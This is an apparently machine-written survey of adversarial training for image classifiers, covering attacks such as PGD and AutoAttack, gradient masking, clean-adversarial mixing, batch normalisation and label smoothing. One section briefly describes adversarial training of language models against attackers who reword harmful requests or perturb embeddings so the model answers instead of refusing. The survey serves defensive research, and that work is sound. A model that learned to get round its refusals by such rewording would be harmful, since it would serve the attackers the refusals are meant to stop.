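# Mixup, soft labels and clean-adversarial mixing in adversarial training

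## Adversarial training, its cost in clean accuracy, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable weights that training fits to labelled pictures. Someone with access to such a network can make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

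Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence. It generates adversarial examples against the network's current weights throughout training and trains the network on them. The resulting networks resist small perturbations far better than ordinary ones, though still imperfectly, but they are less accurate on clean (unperturbed) pictures. Researchers have proposed many remedies for this drop in accuracy that add little computation, such as putting clean pictures back into the training batch, blending pictures with each other, or softening the labels.

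Any claim for such a remedy rests on two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack with a specified perturbation limit. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the strength of the attack, and much of the robustness reported in published work has turned out to reflect weak attacks.

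### The training objective and the basic attacks

Let x be an image, y its correct class and δ a change to its pixels. The changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if the network assigns it to a class other than y and δ stays within the perturbation limit ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel (written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). The usual limit on CIFAR-10, the field's standard set of small photographs, is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

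Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

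The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training against that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so everything depends on the approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

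$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here Π clips the result back to within ε of the original image. PGD usually starts from a random point within that limit, and is sometimes run several times from different random points. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for plain adversarial training but badly for many later defences.

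The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a form of the attack that maximises L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖ over altered images x′ and searches for the λ that yields the smallest successful change. Later papers often use "CW" more loosely, for PGD run on the loss that Carlini and Wagner favoured.

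### What the defence costs

A few datasets and networks recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. SVHN has close-up photographs of digits from house numbers, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing. ResNet-18 is a fairly small 18-layer network with shortcut connections that carry each block's input past the block, and PreActResNet-18 is a close variant. WideResNet has the same design with wider layers, and the numbers in a name such as WideResNet-28-10 are the depth and the widening factor.

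*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports that a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 95.57% with ordinary training and 87.68% with adversarial training using 7-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from zero to 45.13%. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is almost the same as the 87.30% quoted for Mądry and colleagues' own network, a slightly different WideResNet, even though the paper's baseline trains on clean and adversarial images together, which might be expected to reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

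The loss in clean accuracy grows with the difficulty of the task. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) found that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 74.88% to 55.11%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a 50-layer ResNet lost about 25 percentage points, though with training perturbations of up to 16/255.

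Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy is still disputed. Balaji and colleagues attribute the loss to using the same perturbation limit for every image. Some images are so close to another class that a change of 8/255 turns them into plausible members of it; their example is an image of a bird with images of deer inside that limit. A network that gives the same answer throughout that region must misclassify some deer. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites a different explanation, Preetum Nakkiran's argument that models lose accuracy because they are too simple, since robust classification needs more complex functions than ordinary classification. If that is right, some of the loss should be recoverable.

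TRADES, a widely used variant from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), makes the balance between clean accuracy and robustness adjustable. It adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images. The penalty measures how much the network's predictions differ between a clean image and its perturbed version.

### The loss an attack climbs

PGD follows the gradient of some loss, and the choice matters more than one might expect. A network first produces a raw score for each class, the logits z, and then converts them into probabilities p. The standard loss is cross-entropy:

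$$\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing the network's decisions, so a network can look robust because of rounding. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. Training on soft labels also changes the spread of the logits and can weaken cross-entropy attacks.

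Margin losses avoid the probabilities and compare logits directly. The CW loss is

$$\mathrm{CW}=-z_y+\max_{i\ne y}z_i$$

which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another gap between logits to get the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

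where π₁ and π₃ mark the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling now cancels out. Across 43 published models, the same improved version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. About five points of apparent robustness, on average, came from the attacker's choice of loss.

### AutoAttack

Attacks also differ in their aim and in what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific class chosen in advance. A robustness claim should cover untargeted attacks, since a network that resists those also resists targeted ones. In practice, though, trying several target classes often finds errors that a direct untargeted search misses. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, whereas a black-box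 attacker must query the network or reuse adversarial examples made against another one.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed so that nobody has to tune them:

- APGD-CE runs an untargeted PGD on cross-entropy for 100 iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD uses the same scheme on a targeted form of DLR, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
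- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary into a target class, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13, including some trained by perturbing labels as well as images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

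Even so, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. Exact robust accuracy is in general intractable to compute, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences built on AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Attacks on weak defences most often fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradients that the attack follows are uninformative. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced it to three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences from one leading conference, seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. They found no such problem with adversarial training.

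They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not bring more successes.

In each case, a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, which should not happen if the search works. Such cases appear in published work. *Sabre*, a defence that *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke, had higher robust accuracy under 100 iterations of PGD than under one step of FGSM.

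A defence can show none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation and still fail. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes such a defence, which injects random noise into the network and fails once the attacker averages gradients over the noise.

### What an adaptive attack adds

AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every network. To design an adaptive attack, researchers identify which component of a particular defence makes ordinary attacks fail, then work around it. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy worked against every defence, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

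A standard attack can greatly overestimate robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues suspected the rule that combines the predictions, so they replaced it with a plain average in a copy of the classifier, built adversarial examples against the copy, and tested them on the original. Robust accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but sampling error can't explain a fall of fifty points.

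That defence is hard for AutoAttack to evaluate because it is randomised, which is why RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers. AutoAttack looks more reliable on deterministic networks. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested nearly 50 defences with an automated attack that learns good starting directions for each network. The robust accuracy they measured was only about 0.1 points lower on average than under AutoAttack. Mixup and soft-label methods mostly produce deterministic networks, so AutoAttack seems a fair first test for them. This result doesn't prove that AutoAttack is reliable, since Liu and colleagues' attack is also automatic and could miss the same weaknesses.

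### The yardstick

If a new method gains four points of clean accuracy but loses one point of robust accuracy, whether that is progress depends on the trade-off plain adversarial training already offers. Training with a smaller perturbation limit also raises clean accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.66% with a training limit of 16/255, 72.18% with 12/255, 79.90% with 8/255 and 87.85% with 4/255. Halving the usual limit of 8/255 therefore raised clean accuracy by about eight points.

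Raising the perturbation limit can lower clean accuracy substantially while barely improving robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of ReBAT, a recent adversarial training method, one of which raises the limit to 10/255 partway through training. The larger limit lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.72% to 50.91%. A method that gains four points of clean accuracy and loses a little robustness may therefore have achieved no more than a lower limit would.

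Balaji and colleagues used plain adversarial training to train networks at fixed perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, then plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy for these networks and for their own method. Their method gives each training image its own limit, which rises when PGD fails to fool the network on that image and falls when PGD succeeds. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.26% clean accuracy and 41.16% robust accuracy under PGD-1000, against 83.20% and 42.36% for plain adversarial training at 8/255. The method counts as an advance because its point lies beyond the curve formed by the fixed limits. Their white-box tests used only PGD, so the size of the advantage under AutoAttack remains open.

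By the same standard, any remedy for lost clean accuracy has to beat a plain network of the same architecture whose smaller training limit gives the same clean accuracy. Both networks have to be tested with the same attack and the same perturbation limit, because rankings can change with the limit. Balaji and colleagues' network trained at 2/255 did better than the one trained at 8/255 against small perturbations and worse against large ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the test limit for ten published defences on ImageNet, and every model moved by at least two places in the AutoAttack ranking.

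## Training on clean and adversarial examples in the same batch

The most direct way to recover clean accuracy is to go on showing the network clean images. Training then minimises a weighted average of the loss on clean images and the loss on their adversarial versions:

$$L_w=(1-w)\,L(\theta,x,y)+w\,L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)$$

The mixing weight w is 0 in ordinary training and 1 when the network trains only on adversarial examples. Setting w = 1/2 gives the half-half loss, the equal average of the clean and adversarial terms. Interpolated adversarial training starts from the same two terms.

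### Choosing the weight

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set w = 1/2 and generated the adversarial images with FGSM. This was their first guess for w, and it worked well enough that they tried no other values. They partly wanted a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training images and so raises its accuracy on new ones. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the adversarial term raised clean accuracy from 99.06% to 99.16%, and a larger network averaged 99.22%. Robust accuracy under FGSM rose from 10.6% to 82.1%, with a perturbation limit of a quarter of the pixel range.

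Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and multiplied the loss on each of those by 0.3. The adversarial share of the total weight, w, is therefore 0.3 × 16 / (16 + 0.3 × 16), or about 0.23.

On ImageNet, the adversarial images slightly lowered clean accuracy instead of raising it. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a regulariser helps on small datasets because it reduces overfitting, but that ImageNet networks still made many errors on their own training images, so a further constraint did more harm than good. They also varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32. Going from 4 to 16 raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 65.8% to 75.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 77.6%. Going from 16 to 32 raised robust accuracy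 only to 75.8% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.3%.

Those robust accuracies were measured with a single-step attack towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step several times, robust accuracy at 16/255 fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. Their comparison therefore shows how many adversarial images a network needs to resist a weak attack, but not how many it needs to resist PGD.

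Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term. Their objective was to minimise the worst loss within the perturbation limit, and the clean image lies within that limit, so its loss can never exceed the worst one. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, a separate clean term would add nothing. They also cited Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the loss at the worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the functions are smooth enough. Replacing each image with its adversarial version and training as usual is therefore a sound way to reduce that loss. Real networks violate the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments.

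In practice the worst-case loss stays well above zero, so the clean term does change the outcome. Network size also affects the outcome. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks learned the task from clean images. When a network has too little capacity to do well on both clean and adversarial examples, w determines how it trades one off against the other.

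### What the weight trades

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training could produce only two classifiers. Classifier A has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Classifier B has 87% and 46%. Moving from A to B loses 8 points on clean images and gains 46 on adversarial ones, so the weighted accuracy favours B when

$$46\,w>8\,(1-w),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>\tfrac{8}{54}\approx 0.15$$

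Below 0.15 the best choice is A, above it the best choice is B, and no weight produces anything in between.

If we add a classifier C with 91% clean accuracy and 35% robust accuracy, C overtakes A at w = 4/39 (about 0.10) and B overtakes C at w = 4/15 (about 0.27), so the single jump becomes two smaller ones. Real training can reach a very large number of intermediate networks, so the preferred one shifts a little with each change in w. On a smooth curve of such networks, the best network is the one where gaining one more percentage point of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by w/(1 − w) percentage points, which is one point when the weights are equal.

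Training also minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the predicted probabilities, so raising w slightly makes the network a little less confident on some clean images, and it misclassifies them only when w rises further. Protecting some images also reduces clean accuracy more than protecting others, as in Balaji and colleagues' example of the bird and the deer, so each image in effect has its own threshold for w.

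The adversarial images have more influence on training than their weight in the formula suggests. A network fits clean images more easily, so their loss is soon small and contributes little to the gradient. Even at w = 1/2, most of the gradient probably comes from the adversarial half. As one would then expect, the equally weighted loss on CIFAR-10 produces a network much closer to a fully adversarially trained one than to an ordinary one.

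### The half-half loss measured

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained networks with plain adversarial training, the half-half loss, and their own method, Generalist. They tested all the networks with PGD-20 and AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
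| | Half-half loss | 87.34% | 44.51% | 40.06% |
| | Generalist | 89.09% | 50.01% | 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial only | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
| | Half-half loss | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% |
| | Generalist | 91.03% | 56.88% | 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 60.10% | 28.22% | 23.87% |
| | Half-half loss | 60.87% | 22.64% | 19.17% |
| | Generalist | 62.97% | 29.48% | 23.96% |
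| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial only | 57.74% | 29.07% | 25.64% |
| | Half-half loss | 63.75% | 26.11% | 22.98% |
| | Generalist | 66.66% | 30.47% | 26.86% |

The half-half loss raised clean accuracy and lowered AutoAttack accuracy in all four cases, but by widely varying amounts. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 gained 3.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.3 points of AutoAttack accuracy, while the WideResNet gained 2.0 and lost 1.3. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 gained 0.8 and lost 4.7, while the WideResNet gained 6.0 and lost 2.7. A weak baseline probably accounts for some of the WideResNet's 6.0-point gain, since plain adversarial training left it with lower clean accuracy than the much smaller ResNet-18. On both datasets, the larger network lost less AutoAttack accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gained, which fits the idea that limited capacity causes the trade-off.

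Even for a method this simple, the measured loss of robustness depends on the attack. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls by 0.06 points under PGD-20 and by 1.3 points under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD-20 alone would have suggested that the gain in clean accuracy came with almost no loss of robustness.

Weakening the training attack also raises clean accuracy, so the half-half loss should be compared with that approach. Wang and colleagues included friendly adversarial training, which limits the strength of the adversarial examples. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.72% clean accuracy and 43.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than with the half-half loss. It also did better on both measures with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With the WideResNet, neither method was clearly ahead. On this evidence, a weaker attack would recover at least as much clean accuracy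 as adding clean images to the batch, with the same or a smaller loss of robustness.

### Separate learners with averaged weights

With the half-half loss, one set of weights receives the sum of two gradients that may pull in different directions. Generalist splits the tasks between two copies of the same network. One copy, or base learner, trains only on clean images and the other only on adversarial images made with ten PGD steps. A third copy, the global learner, never trains on images directly. After each training step it moves slightly towards a weighted average of the other two:

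$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here γ acts as the mixing weight, but it mixes network parameters rather than losses. The base learners train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs (passes through the training set). After that, the procedure copies the global learner's parameters back into both of them every few epochs, which keeps them from drifting apart. Only the global learner runs at test time, so the final classifier is no larger than an ordinary one.

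The separation lets each task have its own training settings, whereas a joint loss has to use the same settings for both. For the ResNet-18, the clean learner starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and the adversarial learner with 0.01. The penalty on large weights is seven times stronger for the adversarial learner.

Generalist had higher clean accuracy and higher AutoAttack accuracy than plain adversarial training in all four comparisons, though the robust gain was only 0.09 points on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18. This is a better result than the half-half loss achieved anywhere. The global learner is a running average over many training steps, and Wang and colleagues note that such averaging often raises both accuracies by itself. Some of the gain may come from this averaging rather than from separating the tasks. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where a 50-layer ResNet went from 64.02%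 to 65.48% clean accuracy and from 34.96% to 35.88% under AutoAttack at 4/255, measured on 5,000 images. Differences that small are hard to tell from chance.

### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a steady scale. For each channel, such a layer takes the values h across the whole batch, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputs

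$$a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

where training adjusts the scale a and the offset b. At test time the layer uses running averages of μ and σ stored during training, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others.

When a batch mixes clean and adversarial images, batch normalization computes a single μ and σ that may fit neither group. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares two 26-layer ResNets, one trained on clean ImageNet images and one on adversarial images, and shows that their stored means and variances differ clearly. The networks also have different weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the images. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) kept separate statistics for clean and adversarial images inside a single network with shared filters. The statistics still differed,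 and adversarial images produced the larger means and variances.

Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 30 PGD steps, then attacked it with 2,000 steps. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when they weighted clean and adversarial images equally, and 39.2% when they removed the clean images. The mixed network's robust accuracy kept falling with more attack steps, while the network trained only on adversarial images levelled off.

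They then gave the mixed network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and left every other layer shared. Through the adversarial layers, robust accuracy was 38.3%, almost what training without clean images achieves. Separate layers also made the result less dependent on the strength of the training attack, as these robust accuracies under the 2,000-step attack show:

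| PGD steps in training | Adversarial images only | Both, shared layers | Both, separate layers (adversarial set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | about 0% | 31.2% |

With shared layers, a shorter training attack eliminated the robustness. A plausible reason is that the clean loss favours fragile patterns that predict the class well, and the adversarial loss penalises them only when the training attack exploits them. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended putting clean and adversarial images in the same batch so that batch normalisation would work. They trained on one-step attacks, and their strong results on single-step tests would have hidden this problem.

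The problem depends on the setting. Xie and Yuille did not see it on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and they cite earlier work in which mixed training stayed robust on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the two sets of statistics differ less when perturbations are smaller and images are simpler. This would explain why the half-half loss is only a few points worse on CIFAR-10.

### Two classifiers in one network

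Separate layers do not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because the clean and adversarial layers give two different classifiers. With the clean layers, Xie and Yuille's network had a clean accuracy of 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images. With the adversarial layers, it had a robust accuracy of 38.3%, but its clean accuracy was only 64.4%, not far above the 62.3% of plain adversarial training.

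Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, measured robustness with each set of parameters. They trained a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. When they duplicated only the scales and offsets of its normalisation layers, the clean mode had 83.63% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under PGD-40, while the robust mode had 77.65% and 50.02%. A user who doesn't know whether someone has tampered with an image doesn't know which mode to choose, and an attacker could also fool a detector added to make the choice.

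The duplicated part can be tiny. A Vision Transformer processes a learned vector, called the classification token, alongside the image patches. Duplicating that token added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million and gave almost the same results, with 83.56% clean accuracy in clean mode and 49.87% robust accuracy in robust mode. Without any duplicated part, equal weights produced 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness.

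Rebuffi and colleagues disagree with Xie and Yuille about why separation works. They trained a 50-layer ResNet in which clean and adversarial images shared μ and σ but had their own a and b. It was as robust as a network with fully separate layers, so separate statistics are not necessary. They also tested group normalisation, which computes its statistics from one image at a time and so never mixes the two kinds of image. Xie and Yuille had reported 39.0% robust accuracy for a network trained on both kinds of image with shared group normalisation, but when Rebuffi and colleagues trained such a network, its robustness was unstable and had almost vanished by the end of training.

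Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the attack. Xie and Yuille used a targeted attack, with one class chosen at random out of 1,000, which is weaker than the untargeted attack Rebuffi and colleagues used. This is a good reason to distrust the 39.0% figure. But the training also differed. Rebuffi and colleagues used two PGD steps and Xie and Yuille used thirty, and mixed training with shared batch normalisation is very sensitive to the number of steps. These experiments do not show whether a network with shared group normalisation, trained with a 30-step attack, would remain robust to an untargeted attack.

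Xie and Yuille also found that the shared filters need adversarial training. They took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they retrained the same layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, robust accuracy stayed at 0%. Filters learned from adversarial images evidently contain much of the information needed to classify clean ones.

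### AdvProp and choosing the balance at test time

AdvProp (Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses separate batch normalisation layers to raise clean accuracy and does not try to preserve robustness. The adversarial images serve as a regulariser, much as they did for Goodfellow and colleagues. The same effect appears in the Vision Transformer, a newer architecture. On ImageNet, ordinary training gave 82.64% clean accuracy, and training with two classification tokens gave 83.56% in clean mode. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 94.63% to 97.07% when perturbations were limited to 2/255 during training. Too large a limit reverses the gain on some datasets. On SVHN, ordinary training gave 97.88% clean accuracy, compared with 98.38% for a limit of 1/255 and 96.18% for 8/255. These gains are not evidence about adversarially robust classifiers, because the clean mode has no robustness.

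Separate tokens also change the effect of the mixing weight w. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the clean mode's clean accuracy to 83.76% and the robust mode's robust accuracy to 52.19%. A trade-off between clean and robust accuracy appeared only above 0.6. Sharing a network still lowered the robust mode's robust accuracy, which was 49.55% under a combination of AutoAttack and another multi-target attack, compared with 54.15% for a network trained on adversarial images alone.

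Since the modes differ in so few parameters, a user can also blend them. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two tokens with a weight β on the clean one, and found that increasing β from 0 to 1 moved the classifier smoothly from robust to accurate. This blend needs only one pass through the network, while running both modes and averaging their predicted probabilities gave a somewhat better trade-off but took twice the computation. Once-for-all adversarial training also lets the user set the balance at test time without retraining. With either approach, each setting still gives a single classifier with one clean accuracy and one robust accuracy.

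Blending weights fails when the networks were trained independently. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged all the weights of two such Vision Transformers, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial images. Clean and adversarial accuracy both dropped as soon as they mixed in any of the second network's weights. This may explain why Generalist keeps copying the averaged weights back into its learners.

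### The mixing ratio in language models

Adversarial training of language models raises a similar question about proportions. In this setting, an attacker alters a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. The attacker can reword the request or, with access to the model, perturb the embeddings, which are the numerical vectors that represent its words. Perturbing embeddings takes little enough computation to do throughout training, but models trained that way remain vulnerable to rewording. *MIXAT* (2025) combines the two by perturbing the embeddings of reworded requests.

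Its mixing ratio is the probability that a training batch uses reworded requests instead of the original ones. Both kinds of batch are attacked, so this ratio is not equivalent to the weight w in the image papers. A loss on a separate set of ordinary text replaces the clean term.

The paper varies the ratio in steps of 0.1 on Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and tests each version on 40 harmful requests. With no reworded requests in training, the model withstood every attack on 25% of the harmful requests. A ratio of 0.1 raised that to 77.5%. From 0.2 upwards, the figure varied between 80% and 95% with no visible trend. The best and worst of these results came from neighbouring ratios, 0.6 and 0.7, and differed by six requests.

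Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed between 55.8% and 56.3% at every ratio of clean to adversarial examples. The share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model agreed to answer varied much more, from 41.2% to 93.6%. Changing only the random seed moved that share between 62.8% and 88.4%, so the ratio may explain little of the variation.

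## Label smoothing and other soft labels on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, an adversarial example normally keeps the original image's one-hot label, which puts all the probability on a single class. A soft label spreads some of the probability over the other classes. Several papers report that softening the labels raises both clean and robust accuracy. Some of the reported robustness is doubtful, though, because soft labels can make a network harder to attack with standard methods without making it more robust.

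### Label smoothing and the logits

Label smoothing is the simplest way to make a soft label. With K classes, the true class y gets a fixed share λ and the other classes divide the rest equally:

$$q_y=\lambda,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-\lambda}{K-1}\ \text{ for } i\ne y$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the label and the network's probabilities, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ. Some papers instead mix the one-hot label with a uniform label, giving the uniform label weight α, so the true class gets λ = 1 − α + α/K. With ten classes, the true class gets 0.91 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.9 it gets 0.19, about twice the 0.09 on each of the other classes.

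The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the label. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so a soft label sets a finite optimal gap between the true logit and the others. With ten classes and a label that gives the true class λ = 0.9, each wrong class gets 0.1/9, so the ratio is 81 and the optimal gap is ln 81, or about 4.4. A larger gap raises the loss. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

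The logits of real networks follow this formula closely. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of smoothing. Without smoothing, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15. At α = 0.5, the formula gives a best lead of ln 11, or 2.4, and the logits ranged from −0.3 to 2.2. At α = 0.9, the formula gives 0.75, and the logits ranged from −0.08 to 0.7.

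A smaller lead does not make a network more robust, or less. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treat the network as roughly linear near an image and estimate the smallest perturbation that lets class i overtake the true class:

$$\varepsilon_i\approx\frac{z_y-z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_i\|_1}$$

The numerator is the lead, and the denominator measures how fast a change to the pixels can reduce it. Halving every logit halves both and leaves the ratio unchanged. Smoothing therefore helps only if it shrinks the gradients more than the lead. In Shafahi and colleagues' measurements, adversarial training did this, but smoothing alone did not. On MNIST, smoothing reduced the lead enough to cancel the benefit of smaller gradients, and robustness fell slightly.

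### How soft labels can mislead an attack

Since the probabilities sum to one, the cross-entropy gradient that Croce and Hein give, which PGD usually follows, can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y)$$

Each bracket is the direction in which wrong class i gains fastest on the true class. The attack moves along the sum of these directions, weighted by the probabilities. Label smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes the same probability. When it succeeds, the attack follows the plain average of the nine directions, which may not lead to the nearest class boundary.

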